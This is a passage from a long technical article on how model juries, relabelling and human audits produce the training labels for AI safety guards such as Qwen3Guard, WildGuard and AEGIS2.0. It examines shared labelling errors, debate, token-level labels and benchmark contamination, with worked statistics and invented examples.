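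If the three members of that jury had made independent mistakes, the majority would have been right about 97% of the time. Some of the gap may come from the marking. A program decided which judgements were correct, and Laddha and colleagues warn that it can misread unusual answers. When it does, every judge that got the example right is marked wrong, so the judges appear to share an error. Safety labels have a similar problem, since the human labels used to check a jury also contain mistakes.

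None of these three projects measured safety labels, so their numbers don't carry over directly. Safety labellers might share fewer errors, because many examples are plainly safe or plainly dangerous and good models rarely get them wrong, or more, because companies train their models towards similar ideas of harm. But shared errors appeared in language inference, exam questions, preferences and the marking of answers, so it would be surprising if safety labels were an exception. Without a measurement, a developer shouldn't assume that three labellers provide three independent votes.

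### A jury from one family

Qwen's labellers all came from one developer, so they are likely to share errors. They probably have much of their training data in common, and the same company decided what they should refuse. If Qwen's models misclassify certain privacy violations, adding another Qwen model is unlikely to correct the error.

The size of this effect is uncertain. On the larger leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that coming from the same company raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 points, and having the same architecture raised it by about 8. Kohli found a smaller difference on MNLI, where the correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones. At those correlations, three models from one company would be worth 1.6 independent votes, and three from different companies would be worth 1.7. The gap was wider on RewardBench,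 at about 1.4 votes for the same company and 1.6 for different ones. Kohli's figures come from only two same-company pairs, neither from Qwen.

Choosing labellers from different companies therefore helps less than one might expect. The three most correlated pairs on MNLI were all from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each company, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 votes, less than the full nine were worth. A mixed jury probably shares fewer errors than one drawn from a single family, but it may still share many.

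The jury for AEGIS2.0 was only partly mixed, since two of its three models came from Mistral and could outvote the third whenever they made the same mistake. Ghosh and colleagues did consider this problem, and left out a fourth model, Nemotron-4-340B, partly because its labels closely matched those of the two Mistral models. But close agreement doesn't show that models make the same errors, because two excellent labellers would also agree nearly all the time. Examples with known labels are needed to tell whether models agree because they are accurate or because they share errors.

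A developer with a human-labelled validation set could use it to calculate r. Kohli's estimates stabilised after about 200 examples, but his models were wrong on about a third of them. Labellers that are wrong 10% of the time would make the same number of errors in about 650 examples. Qwen had human labels and several labellers but doesn't report how the labellers' errors overlapped.

Models may also be too lenient when they label text from their own family. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's exam answers, the marker gave weaker models too much credit because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. The effect was often stronger when both models came from the same company. Some of the responses that Qwen's labelling models judged came from a Qwen base model. It is unknown whether the labellers were too lenient with these, because judging harm is a different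 task from marking exam answers.

### Debate instead of a vote

In an ordinary vote, each model labels each example without access to the other models' reasoning. Some developers have the models debate before voting, hoping that a good argument will correct a mistake.

*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) uses debate to check synthetic examples for guards that enforce a company's own rules, such as a ban on revealing employees' locations. A generator model writes an example that should have a certain label and gives a reason for the label. An "advocate" then defends the label and never changes its position. Two judges give their own verdicts, read the arguments and may revise their verdicts in a second round. If both accept the label, the example joins the training set. Otherwise, the generator uses the judges' objections to rewrite the example. If the example keeps failing, the system discards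 it.

Checking the examples by debate made the guard much more accurate. On a test set labelled by people, a guard trained on examples that had passed the debate was right 85% of the time, compared with 58% for a guard trained on unchecked examples. When a single model criticised and revised its own examples, the figure was 53%, slightly worse than with no checking.

But Mazza and Levi didn't compare the debate with a plain vote, so the gain might come mainly from having two judges and discarding what they reject, or from rewriting the failures, with the arguments adding little. They also used GPT-5-mini for every role. If it gets a rule wrong, the generator, the advocate and both judges may all make the same mistake.

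The fixed advocate creates another risk. In a printed example about health advice, one judge changes its verdict partly because "both other agents" disagree with it. The final label looks correct in this case, but one of those two agents was the advocate, which would have defended a wrong label just as persistently.

In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a guard that also marks the words that make a prompt safe or unsafe. To label those words, they questioned a single model, GPT-4o-mini, instead of taking a vote. They asked it why a prompt was safe and, separately, why the same prompt was unsafe, so one question was always misleading. They kept the model's word labels only if it rejected the false assumption and accepted the true one, and then used only the words that appeared in both answers. They report that this generalised better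 than labels from a jury of models. The method needs the correct label for the whole prompt beforehand, so it can't replace the vote that provides that label.

Laddha and colleagues tested debate as a way to reach verdicts, and in every setup it was less accurate than the strongest participating model working alone. Three models judged an answer separately, then criticised each other's reasoning and revised their verdicts for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, the majority decided. Three copies of Qwen3-4B scored 87.04% after debating, compared with 87.81% for one copy without debate. The best debate between different models scored 3.3 points below its strongest member.

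The team argues that a right-or-wrong verdict gives the models little to debate, so a confident mistake can spread to a model that was right at first. Debate also removes any independence the labellers had, because each one reads the others' answers before its final vote.

The two results are compatible because the systems had different tasks. Mazza and Levi could reject or rewrite a doubtful example, while the debaters in *SLMJURY* had to reach a verdict on every answer. One team also compared debate with no checking, while the other compared it with a strong single judge. A developer who can generate unlimited examples can reasonably filter them by requiring two judges to agree. For labelling a fixed set of prompts and responses, there is no good evidence here that debate is better than a plain vote, and it costs several times as much to run.

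## Relabelling the data with models trained on it

After the vote, Qwen saw that some labels were still wrong and very few examples were labelled "controversial", so it trained new models on the voted labels and used those models to relabel the data. The first round of relabelling found controversial examples, and the second corrected mistakes.

### A strict model and a loose model

The first round relies on the effect that the ratio of safe to unsafe training examples has on a guard's strictness. Qwen found that a guard trained on twice as many safe as unsafe examples was more permissive than one trained on equal numbers. It classified some borderline test examples as safe that the other classified as unsafe. A developer can therefore make a guard stricter or looser without changing any labels.

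The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the training data into two equal halves, A and B.
2. Train two models on half A, one strict and one loose, using different ratios of safe to unsafe examples.
3. Have both models label every example in half B. If they agree, their verdict becomes the label. If they conflict, the label becomes "controversial".
4. Swap the halves, so that models trained on B label A.

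Qwen chose the ratios using its human-labelled validation set but doesn't publish them. It describes step 3 as a majority vote, which with two voters means both must agree. Even if the old label counted as a third vote, two models that agreed would outvote it.

A little arithmetic shows which examples end up as controversial. Take the odds that an example is unsafe, meaning the probability of "unsafe" divided by the probability of "safe". If a model learns these odds accurately, changing the training mix multiplies them:

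new odds = odds after balanced training × (unsafe examples / safe examples)

Suppose the strict model is trained on two unsafe examples for every safe one, and the loose model on the reverse. Compared with a model trained on balanced data, the strict model doubles the odds that an example is unsafe, and the loose model halves them. Their labels differ when the balanced model's odds are between 1/2 and 2, which is a probability between 33% and 67%.

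Here are three invented requests, with each model's probability that the request is unsafe. A model labels a request unsafe if the probability is above 50%.

| Request | Label from the vote | Balanced model | Strict model | Loose model | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I blow up 50 balloons before a party? | Unsafe | 5% | 10% | 3% | Safe |
| How do I open a suitcase without the combination? | Safe | 45% | 62% | 29% | Controversial |
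| Write a poem mocking my classmate's ears | Unsafe | 95% | 97% | 90% | Unsafe |

The vote mislabelled the balloon question, perhaps because of the words "blow up", and the two models correct the label. The suitcase question could come from the owner or a thief, and the two models label it differently. The mocking poem keeps its label.

Qwen's description of the two models contradicts itself. Qwen reports that extra safe examples make a model permissive, but then says it trained the strict model on extra safe examples and the loose one on extra unsafe examples. The first statement fits both the arithmetic and the experience of Lenin and colleagues, whose guard missed more harm after they added safe examples without similar unsafe ones. Qwen most likely swapped the two descriptions by mistake. The labels don't depend on which model has which name, but a developer who copies the method should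 give the strict model more unsafe examples.

A more serious concern is that the new label is meant for content whose harmfulness depends on context or policy, but the procedure finds examples near the models' decision boundary. These often overlap, as with the suitcase, but a badly translated prompt could also be near the boundary because the models can't interpret it. And if people disagree about a subject but Qwen's labellers all gave the same confident answer, the two new models will probably agree as well, and the example won't be labelled controversial.

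### Why models don't relabel their own half

A model can memorise the labels it trains on, including the wrong ones. If it then relabels the same examples, it will mostly repeat the labels it memorised.

In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how often image classifiers disagree with the labels they were trained on. On a dataset with 39.4% wrong labels, the model disagreed with 39.5% of the labels after two passes through the data, but only 0.6% after 40 passes. Across datasets with 8% to 58% wrong labels, the fully trained models disagreed with at most 1.9% of the labels.

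Developers usually train guards for far fewer than 40 passes, so the guards should memorise less. Splitting the data is still a precaution with little downside, since it left each of Qwen's models about 595,000 examples to learn from.

*Confident Learning* (2019), an established method for finding label errors, also relies on a model's predictions for examples it wasn't trained on. Li and colleagues tested the method by splitting their data into four parts and checking each part with a model trained on the other three. On average, 85% of the labels it flagged were wrong, and it flagged 93 labels for every 100 errors in the data, so it found roughly four in five of the errors.

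The precaution works only if the halves are independent. Qwen doesn't say whether it kept the translations of each example in the same half. If a mislabelled English prompt is in half A and its Korean translation, with the same wrong label, is in half B, a model trained on A has learned the mistake it is supposed to catch in B.

### What the controversial label adds to the scores

A guard with three labels can run in two modes. Strict mode counts "controversial" as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. To test the new label, Qwen compared 4-billion-parameter guards trained with and without it. The table shows their F1 scores on three tests of prompt classification, followed by averages calculated from Qwen's individual results:

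| Guard | ToxicChat | OpenAI's moderation test | Aegis | Average, seven prompt tests | Average, seven response tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the label | 71.1% | 70.2% | 86.1% | 85.8% | 82.2% |
| With it, strict mode | 66.2% | 67.9% | 90.9% | 85.6% | 83.1% |
| With it, loose mode | 80.9% | 80.2% | 75.3% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| With it, better mode for each test | 80.9% | 80.2% | 90.9% | 89.4% | 83.4% |

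Loose mode raised the score on ToxicChat from 71.1% to 80.9%, because ToxicChat labels borderline prompts more leniently than Aegis does. But it lowered the score on Aegis by nearly 11 points. Averaged over the prompt tests, neither mode beats the guard without the label. The gain of 3.6 points appears only if someone picks the better mode for each test after seeing the scores.

Qwen used this method to calculate its headline averages, including the 90.0% for its largest guard on prompts. In either mode alone, that guard would average about 86%, below the 87.0% of PolyGuard, which has only one mode.

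On the response tests, strict mode alone raised the average by about a point. Nearly all of that gain came from "Think", the test of reasoning traces. The average over the other six tests rose by 0.2 points.

The third label can still be useful, because a company that knows its own rules can try both modes on a sample of its own traffic and keep the better one. But a guard with two labels can also be adjusted by changing how high the probability of "unsafe" must be before it flags something, as Google's ShieldGemma already allows. Qwen didn't compare its two modes with a two-label guard whose threshold was chosen separately for each test, so it is unclear how much of the 3.6 points depends on the third label.

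### Label distillation

In the second round, Qwen split the data into halves again, and models trained on one half relabelled the other. This time it used Qwen3-32B, which has four times as many parameters as the largest Qwen3Guard. Distillation usually means training a small model on a larger model's output. Here that output is corrected labels, so Qwen calls the step label distillation. Qwen doesn't report how many labels changed, or whether the larger model's label always replaced the old one.

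The 4-billion-parameter guard improved slightly after training on the corrected labels. These are the average changes in F1, in percentage points:

| Task | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | +0.47 | +1.10 |
| Responses | +0.50 | +0.76 |

The gain on prompts in strict mode comes entirely from ToxicChat, where the score rose by 3.3 points, because the changes on the other six tests cancel out. The gain in loose mode is more convincing because all seven prompt scores rose.

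Qwen doesn't report repeated training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Its tables also give two strict-mode scores, 88.4% and 85.6%, for what seems to be the same finished guard on WildGuard's test prompts. The higher score is probably correct because it is closer to those of the other two model sizes. Using the lower score would shrink the average strict-mode gain on prompts from 0.47 to 0.07.

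Wrong labels in the tests add more uncertainty. *HaloGuard 1.0* reviewed 1,420 of its guard's apparent errors on public tests and judged the test's label wrong in 731 of them. A half-point change in score could therefore partly reflect better agreement with wrong labels.

Relabelling with a single large model can also change the data much more than these small gains suggest. In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro review 48,218 text examples for a commercial guard, and it changed 20.9% of the labels. It moved 9,738 examples from "failed" to "passed" and only 341 the other way. The team's explanation, that many of the original labels came from matching keywords and were too strict, is plausible, but a more lenient model would produce the same pattern. The team checked samples of the changes but doesn't report how many were correct.

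### Labels for individual tokens

The labels so far apply to a whole prompt or response. Qwen also built a streaming guard, which checks a response while the protected model is still writing it. This guard gives a verdict after each token (a word or part of a word), so its training data has to mark where a response becomes unsafe. Because human annotators often disagree about the exact token, Qwen derived the token labels automatically from responses already labelled "unsafe" or "controversial".

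For each token, the method takes the prefix, which is the response up to and including that token, and applies two tests:

1. Several language models continue the response from the prefix, and the finished Qwen3Guard judges each completed response. The prefix fails if at least 85% of the completed responses are unsafe or controversial.
2. A judge, Qwen3-235B-A22B, reads the prefix alone, with instructions not to guess what comes next. The prefix fails if the judge finds it unsafe already.

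In symbols, let Pᵢ be the prefix that ends at token i, and let Rᵢⱼ be the j-th of k continuations from it:

share(i) = (1/k) × Σⱼ flag(Pᵢ + Rᵢⱼ)

unsafe(i) = 1 if share(i) ≥ 0.85 and judge(Pᵢ) = 1, otherwise 0

Here flag is 1 if the guard labels the completed response unsafe or controversial, and judge is 1 if the judge labels the prefix unsafe. The first token with unsafe(i) = 1 is the boundary. That token and all later ones get the label of the whole response, and earlier tokens are labelled safe. The Qwen team chose the 85% threshold because it matched human labels well in a pilot.

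Suppose a model writes the mocking poem from the earlier example, and the method generates 20 continuations from each prefix:

| Prefix | Continuations flagged | Judge | Token label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Here is | 12 of 20 | Safe | Safe |
| Here is your poem: Sam's ears | 18 of 20 | Safe | Safe |
| Here is your poem: Sam's ears are as big as barn doors | 20 of 20 | Unsafe | Unsafe |

The second row shows why the judge is needed. Nearly every continuation is insulting because the request was for an insult, but the text so far is harmless.

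The method is expensive. A response of 300 tokens, with 20 continuations from each, needs 6,000 continuations and as many verdicts from the guard.

Qwen adapted the idea from its work on mathematics. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained models to find the first wrong step in a solution. They labelled each step by continuing the solution from it several times and checking whether the final answers were correct. A model trained on these labels had an average F1 of 40.1%, compared with 46.5% for one trained on a language model's judgements of the same solutions and 56.5% for one trained on a smaller set of human labels. The continuation labels were noisy partly because a model can reach the right answer from a wrong step.

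The team then kept only the solutions where the continuations and the judge located the error at the same step. This left about 40% of the data, and the resulting model did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. In mathematics, the continuations mainly reduced the amount of training data needed. Qwen hasn't published a similar comparison for the guard, so the compute-heavy half of its method may contribute little.

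The labels also depend on which models write the continuations. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard to predict the average risk of the continuations instead of finding a boundary. The guard flagged 93.8% of unsafe responses by the end of the first unsafe sentence when a small Llama model wrote the continuations, and 85.9% when a small Qwen model wrote them.

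Some streaming guards are trained without token labels. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, describes a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity and learns only from labels for whole responses. Its training gives more weight to tokens that already look risky. The report compares guards by the probability that a random unsafe token gets a higher score than a random safe one. On Ant Group's own test of 210 examples, its best classifier scored 0.960 and the best Qwen3Guard streaming model 0.890. On FineHarm, an outside test, both scored 0.955. The systems differ in many other ways, but the comparison gives no evidence that token labels are necessary.

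Qwen's own evidence on the timing of its guard's flags is weak. Human annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 unsafe responses, and the guard's first flag was in that sentence almost 86% of the time. But Kavumba and colleagues point out that in 91% of these responses the marked sentence is the first sentence of the response, so a guard that always flagged the opening words would have scored higher.

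### Errors that relabelling can and can't remove

Relabelling works best on random mistakes. Suppose the data has 1,000 harmless questions about restoring antique locks, split evenly into halves A and B, and the vote wrongly marked a random 10% of each half as unsafe. Half A then has 450 questions marked safe and 50 similar ones marked unsafe. A model trained on it learns that such questions are safe, and corrects the 50 mistakes in half B.

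Now suppose the labellers all tend to treat locks as a sign of burglary, and the vote marked 90% of the questions as unsafe. The model trained on half A learns to label these questions unsafe, so it keeps the 450 wrong labels in half B and changes the 50 correct ones. Relabelling raises the error rate from 90% to 100%. Splitting the data doesn't help, because the same labellers labelled both halves.

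The same problem applies to every stage of Qwen's method. Qwen models cast the original votes, and other Qwen models relabelled the data and judged the prefixes. If the models share a mistake, each stage is likely to confirm it.

Even if the model's mistakes are independent of the label errors, relabelling helps only if the new model is more accurate than the old labels. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and the model is wrong 10% of the time. Replacing every disputed label would correct 4.5% of the examples but introduce errors in 9.5%, doubling the error rate to 10%. A developer can reduce this risk by changing a label only when the model is very confident. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) does something similar for models that check reasoning steps, after filtering out many of the errors.

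Real labelling errors often follow a pattern. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) notes that correction methods often assume labels are wrong at random, or at a fixed rate for each category, because researchers poorly understand the causes. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared such methods with a human review of 40,000 scanned pages sorted by document type. The reviewers found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the pages, while confident learning, one such method, estimated 2% to 6%. A simpler rule flagged every page where a trained model disagreed with the label. It found 23.5% to 38.4% of the wrong labels, depending on the model, and only 38.3% to 53.3% of its flags were correct. Changing every flagged label would have damaged about as many correct labels as it repaired, or more.

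The random errors that relabelling removes may also be the less harmful kind. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that a small guard lost only 0.81 points of F1 for every 10% of its training labels flipped at random. At that rate, repairing random errors in 6% of the labels would raise F1 by about half a point, which is what Qwen gained. A shared error does more damage within its subject, because the guard learns the wrong rule for that whole subject.

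To find shared errors, a developer needs labels from a source that doesn't make the same mistakes. Qwen had a human-labelled validation set, but it reports how well the labels matched that set only for the voted labels, not for the labels after either round of relabelling.

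## Checking the labels against a small number of human ones

Even when models do nearly all the labelling, a developer needs people to label a small share of the examples. The developer uses these human labels to tune the vote, estimate how many automatic labels are wrong, and test the finished guard.

A developer shouldn't estimate the error rate on the same examples used for tuning. Suppose a developer tries ten voting rules on 200 human-labelled examples, and each rule's true accuracy is 90%. Chance typically moves each score by about two points, so the best of the ten will probably score above 90% and make the labels look better than they are. Tuning on half of the examples and measuring on the other half avoids this. Qwen tuned its vote on a small set of human labels and reports the result on its validation set, but doesn't say whether the two sets are the same.

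Ghosh and colleagues tuned their jury without human labels, choosing its members and instructions by how closely the resulting labels matched WildGuard's. This takes little work, but if WildGuard consistently makes a mistake, a candidate jury that repeats it gets a better score.

### What an F1 above 90% means

Qwen reports an F1 above 90% for its voted safety labels. If precision and recall are equal, a simple formula converts F1 into an error rate:

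share of labels that are wrong = 2 × u × (1 − F1)

Here u is the share of examples that are unsafe. On balanced data, u is 0.5, so an F1 of 0.9 means that one label in ten is wrong. If precision and recall are unequal, the error rate is still between 9% and 11%. It depends more on u. With the same precision and recall, the error rate would be 4% if a fifth of the examples were unsafe and 16% if four fifths were.

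Qwen doesn't report the mix or the size of its validation set. A measured error rate of 10% would have a margin of about 4 points either way with 200 examples, and about 2 points with 1,000. Qwen also doesn't report how many of the 1.19 million training examples have automatic labels, so outsiders can't estimate how many labels are wrong. The F1 covers only the safety level, and Qwen gives no such figure for the automatic harm-category and refusal labels.

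### WildGuard's audit of 500 items

To check WildGuard's labels, Rao and colleagues sampled 500 items that GPT-4 had labelled, collected human labels for them, and compared GPT-4's labels with the annotators' majority vote. The last column of the table shows how well annotators agreed with one another on WildGuard's test set.

| Label | GPT-4 matches the human vote | 95% interval | Agreement between people (Fleiss' kappa) |
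|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt harm | 92% | 90–94% | 0.55 |
| Response harm | 82% | 79–85% | 0.50 |
| Refusal | 95% | 93–97% | 0.72 |

The interval for response harm comes from the usual formula for a proportion:

0.82 ± 1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 500) = 0.82 ± 0.034

This assumes all 500 items counted towards the figure. If only half of them included a response, the interval would be 77% to 87%.

Rao and colleagues take the audit as confirmation that the labels are high quality. That conclusion is reasonable for the prompt and refusal labels but less well supported for response harm. If the sample represents the 35,642 synthetic prompt-response pairs in the training set, people would dispute the response harm label on about 6,400 of them.

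The audit also doesn't show which way GPT-4 erred, which can matter as much as how often. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 responses, but in 13 of the 14 disagreements it called an unsafe response safe. A guard trained on such labels would learn to let some harmful responses through.

Rao and colleagues considered an audit unnecessary for their other sources, including 1,888 prompts from real conversations that OpenAI's Moderation API, an older automatic tool, had labeled. That tool had an F1 of only 25.4% on the real prompts in ToxicChat, so the labels on the 1,888 prompts probably needed checking too.

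### How often people agree with each other

Kappa corrects the observed agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is rare. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), two models judged 250 responses and agreed on 95.2%. One called 21 responses unsafe and the other called 19 unsafe. Two judges assigning the same numbers of labels at random would have agreed 85.3% of the time, so kappa is (0.952 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or 0.67. The counts imply that both models flagged the same 14 responses and disagreed on 12 others.

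Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two annotators, corrected for chance. If safe and unsafe labels are equally common, WildGuard's kappa of 0.50 for response harm means that two annotators agree 75% of the time.

This limits how well any labeller could have done in the audit. If annotators make mistakes independently and two of them agree 75% of the time, each is right about 85% of the time, and a majority of three is right about 94% of the time. Even a perfect labeller would match that majority on only about 94% of items. GPT-4 matched it on 82%, which implies that it was right about 86% of the time, about as often as a single annotator. This estimate is rough, because people share some errors too and the kappa comes from different items, but it suggests that some of the 18% disagreement came from annotators' mistakes.

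Ghosh and colleagues report about 74% agreement between annotators for AEGIS2.0. This isn't directly comparable with the 75%, because their annotators labelled whole conversations and could also choose "Needs Caution" or one of many harm categories.

In *Chain of Risk* (2026), models agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other. Three people and two models rated the severity of harm in 80 examples on a five-point scale. For final responses, two people gave the same rating 84.3% of the time, and a person and a model did so 86.7% of the time. The difference is only about two examples in 80, but there is no sign that the models were worse than an extra annotator. Labeling a large dataset with one model is still riskier than using many equally accurate annotators, because their mistakes partly cancel out.

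### How leaving out ties flatters the result

*GuardTrace-VL* describes a guard for models that handle both images and text. Three vision-language models labelled its examples "safe", "potentially harmful" or "harmful". The paper reports 97.06% agreement between their vote and expert labels on 150 random test examples, after excluding ties in which each model chose a different label.

Excluding ties makes the vote look better than it is because it removes the examples that were hardest for the models. People could often agree on these examples. When experts labelled examples with three-way splits, their Fleiss' kappa was 0.74, higher than any of WildGuard's.

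The researchers don't report how many ties they excluded. No whole number of examples out of 150 gives 97.06%, but 132 out of 136 does, which would mean they dropped 14 ties. In that case, the vote matched the experts' label on 132 of the 150 examples, or 88%.

They also report an accuracy of 95.33%, or 143 out of 150. They probably merged both kinds of harmful content into one label for this figure, so it is a fairer measure of how well the vote separates safe from unsafe. Their precision and recall fit a vote that caught 45 of 49 harmful examples and wrongly flagged three safe ones. With only 49 harmful examples, the true recall could be from about 81% to 97%.

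### Which examples people should check

Labels are wrong more often on examples where the models disagree, which is a reason to send those examples to people. Disputed examples also show where the safety policy is unclear. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 responses, chosen partly because automatic judges disagreed about them. Even after settling their differences, the two considered 108 of the responses ambiguous or only partly harmful. More labels won't help much with examples like these, which need a clearer rule or a label such as "controversial".

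But checking only disputed examples can't reveal the errors that all the labellers share. Suppose a jury labels 10,000 examples. It is unanimous on 9,000, and 5% of those labels are wrong. It is divided on the other 1,000, and 40% of those labels are wrong. The developer can afford 500 human labels.

| Examples people check | Errors corrected | What the developer learns about unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
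| 500 disputed | About 200 | Nothing |
| 200 disputed and 300 unanimous | About 95 | About 5% are wrong, with a margin of 2.5 points |

The second plan corrects fewer errors, but it shows that the unanimous examples contain about 450 wrong labels, more than the 400 among the disputed ones. If many of the wrong unanimous labels are in one category, the developer can rewrite the instructions for that category and relabel its examples.

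The developer must also weight the results. In the second plan, people find 95 errors in 500 examples, or 19%, because disputed examples make up a much larger share of the sample than of the dataset. Weighting each group by its share of the dataset gives an error rate of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40%, or 8.5%.

Agreement between human and automatic labels can depend heavily on how the sample is chosen. In the audit for *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), one annotator agreed with the automatic label on 93 of 100 randomly chosen responses, but on only 15 of 25 chosen from types that were harder to label.

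Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, had three models judge each response in C-SafeQA, a set of 37,660 model responses to risky queries in Chinese. They sensibly had experts check more of the cases where the models disagreed, covering 20% of the unanimous cases, 40% of the two-to-one splits and 80% of the three-way splits. Split cases that experts didn't check kept a fourth model's label.

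Under this scheme, 80% of the unanimous labels get no human check. The checks on the other 20% could show how often the models make the same mistake, but Yang and colleagues don't report how often the experts overturned a unanimous label. They acknowledge that their review could miss errors the models share.

*GuardTrace-VL* tries to show that its three models judged independently by measuring how similar their votes were on 500 examples, all of which had two-to-one splits. In every such split, exactly one of the three pairs of models agrees, so the votes will look fairly independent however the models vote on other examples. The errors that all three models share are in the unanimous examples, which the sample left out.

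Accuracy also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. If a developer spreads 500 human labels evenly over eight categories, each category gets about 62, and a measured error rate of 10% there has a margin of error of 7 or 8 percentage points. It makes sense to check more examples in the categories where the models are weakest.

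### Safety judges on jailbreak responses

Automatic labels can be much less accurate for responses to jailbreaks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges, including Llama Guard 3, with human labels for 6,642 responses from four models to harmful requests. Automated attacks had strengthened most of these requests. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another, while guessing would score 50% on balanced data.

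The choice of responses makes the judges look worse than they would on a typical dataset. People labelled only the responses that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, and they found only 1,437 of them (22%) to be harmful. The sample therefore excludes every response that StrongREJECT had correctly judged harmless. The results show how the judges handle difficult cases, not how often they would be wrong across a whole training set.

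The study also provides direct evidence that safety judges share errors. At least three of the four judges were each right no more than 30% of the time when the other three were all wrong. On some harmful requests, the judges nearly all agreed with each other but consistently disagreed with people. Judges like these would have a low effective number of votes, although the selection by StrongREJECT may exaggerate the overlap in their errors.

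*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) used a better sampling method. Cases on which two judges disagreed made up 40% of its 1,200 responses, and the researchers weighted the results to correct for this. Two of them labelled every response and settled their differences before checking the judges' performance. On responses to two collections of jailbreaks, WildGuard's precision was only 58% and 60%, although its recall was at least 90.7% for each of 12 models. About four in ten of the responses it flagged were safe, so a developer who used it to label such responses would put many safe examples in the unsafe class.

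### Test sets that models helped to label

Models also influence many of the test sets that developers use to evaluate guards. For WildGuard's test set, three people labelled each of 1,725 prompt-response pairs, and the majority decided. Rao and colleagues then ran GPT-4 on the same pairs and rechecked the labels it disagreed with. This catches careless mistakes but misses errors that GPT-4 shared with the annotators. Because there are only two possible labels, every correction also changes a label to match GPT-4's. GPT-4 labelled much of WildGuard's training data too, so the test probably favours WildGuard slightly.

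The AEGIS2.0 test set has a similar weakness. Its 1,984 examples come from the same dataset as the training examples, so the jury of models decided many of the response labels in both. If the jury makes a consistent mistake, a guard can learn it in training and then be scored as correct for repeating it in the test.

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 examples from nine existing datasets, relabelled under one list of 15 harm categories. Three models, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, labelled the examples first. If all three agreed on both the safety label and the categories, the team accepted their answer, which settled 20,133 examples (62%). People judged only the other 12,327, although the paper calls the relabelled benchmark "human-annotated".

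Mo and colleagues trained and tested their annotators and checked samples of their work every day, but they describe no human check of the unanimous labels. Requiring the models to agree on categories as well should remove some errors. Still, if 5% of the unanimous labels were wrong, the benchmark would have about 1,000 wrong answers, and guards that made the same mistakes would score higher.

### What benchmark scores reveal about training labels

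A guard may score high on a benchmark only because it has learned to fit one collection of data. The largest Qwen3Guard model had an F1 of 80.2% on GuardZoo, which rose to 91.3% after Mo and colleagues trained it on other examples from the same sources. The retrained guard scored only 36.9% on examples from ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation test, which the researchers had relabelled in the same way but left out of the training.

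Scores also depend on whether the test follows the same rules as the training labels. On Qwen's test of politically sensitive prompts in Chinese, its largest guard scored 88.6% in strict mode, while PolyGuard scored 48.3% and WildGuard 17.8%. Qwen's safety policy has a category for such content, so the gap is partly due to Qwen training its guard on the rules behind the test, and it isn't evidence that Qwen labelled its training data more accurately.

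For the same reason, a low score doesn't prove that the training labels were bad. On C-SafeQA's disguised queries, Qwen3Guard caught 60.2% of unsafe responses in strict mode and 45.4% in loose mode, and WildGuard caught 23.1%. But C-SafeQA's rules are unusually strict. For example, an accurate translation of a sentence that praises smoking counts as unsafe. Models also assigned most of its labels, and many of the disguises would be difficult for any guard.

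Good scores across several tests with human labels make it unlikely that the training labels are badly wrong overall. But a developer can't use those scores to tell an error rate of 5% from one of 10%, because random labelling errors barely lower a guard's score. To find the error rate, the developer has to check the training labels directly. Whatever the size of the dataset, 1,000 randomly chosen examples are enough to measure an error rate of 10% to within about 2 points, provided that the people labelling them don't see the automatic labels first.

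## How other models come to define what counts as safe

A guard model learns the idea of safety that its automatic training labels follow. To find out whose idea that is, a developer needs the label provenance, the record of which people or models each label came from. An error rate can't replace this record, because it only measures how often automatic labels differ from one group's human labels. Published datasets often leave the record incomplete, and later teams can misread it.

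### Tracing WildGuard's labels

Several later projects have relied on WildGuard's training set, and Rao and colleagues describe it in enough detail to account for all 86,759 items:

| Part of the training set | Items | Who wrote the prompts | Source of the harm labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic prompts with responses | 35,642 | Models | GPT-4 |
| Synthetic prompts alone | 36,237 | Models | Apparently GPT-4 |
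| Complex answers and their prompts | 3,501 | Mostly GPT-4 | Apparently the instructions for writing them |
| Real conversations | 1,888 | Users | OpenAI's Moderation API |
| Existing safety datasets | 9,491 | People | GPT-4 |

As far as the description shows, no person supplied any of these labels. People wrote the prompts in the last row, which Rao and colleagues call "annotator-written", but GPT-4 decided which ones were harmful. The human labels are in the audit of 500 items and the separate test set.

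The Moderation API also belongs to OpenAI, so a guard trained on this data mostly learns what one company's models classified as harmful in early 2024. OpenAI's staff had some influence on the labels because they decided what GPT-4 should refuse. But someone who uses WildGuard can't look up the rule behind a particular label.

### From WildGuard to the AEGIS2.0 jury

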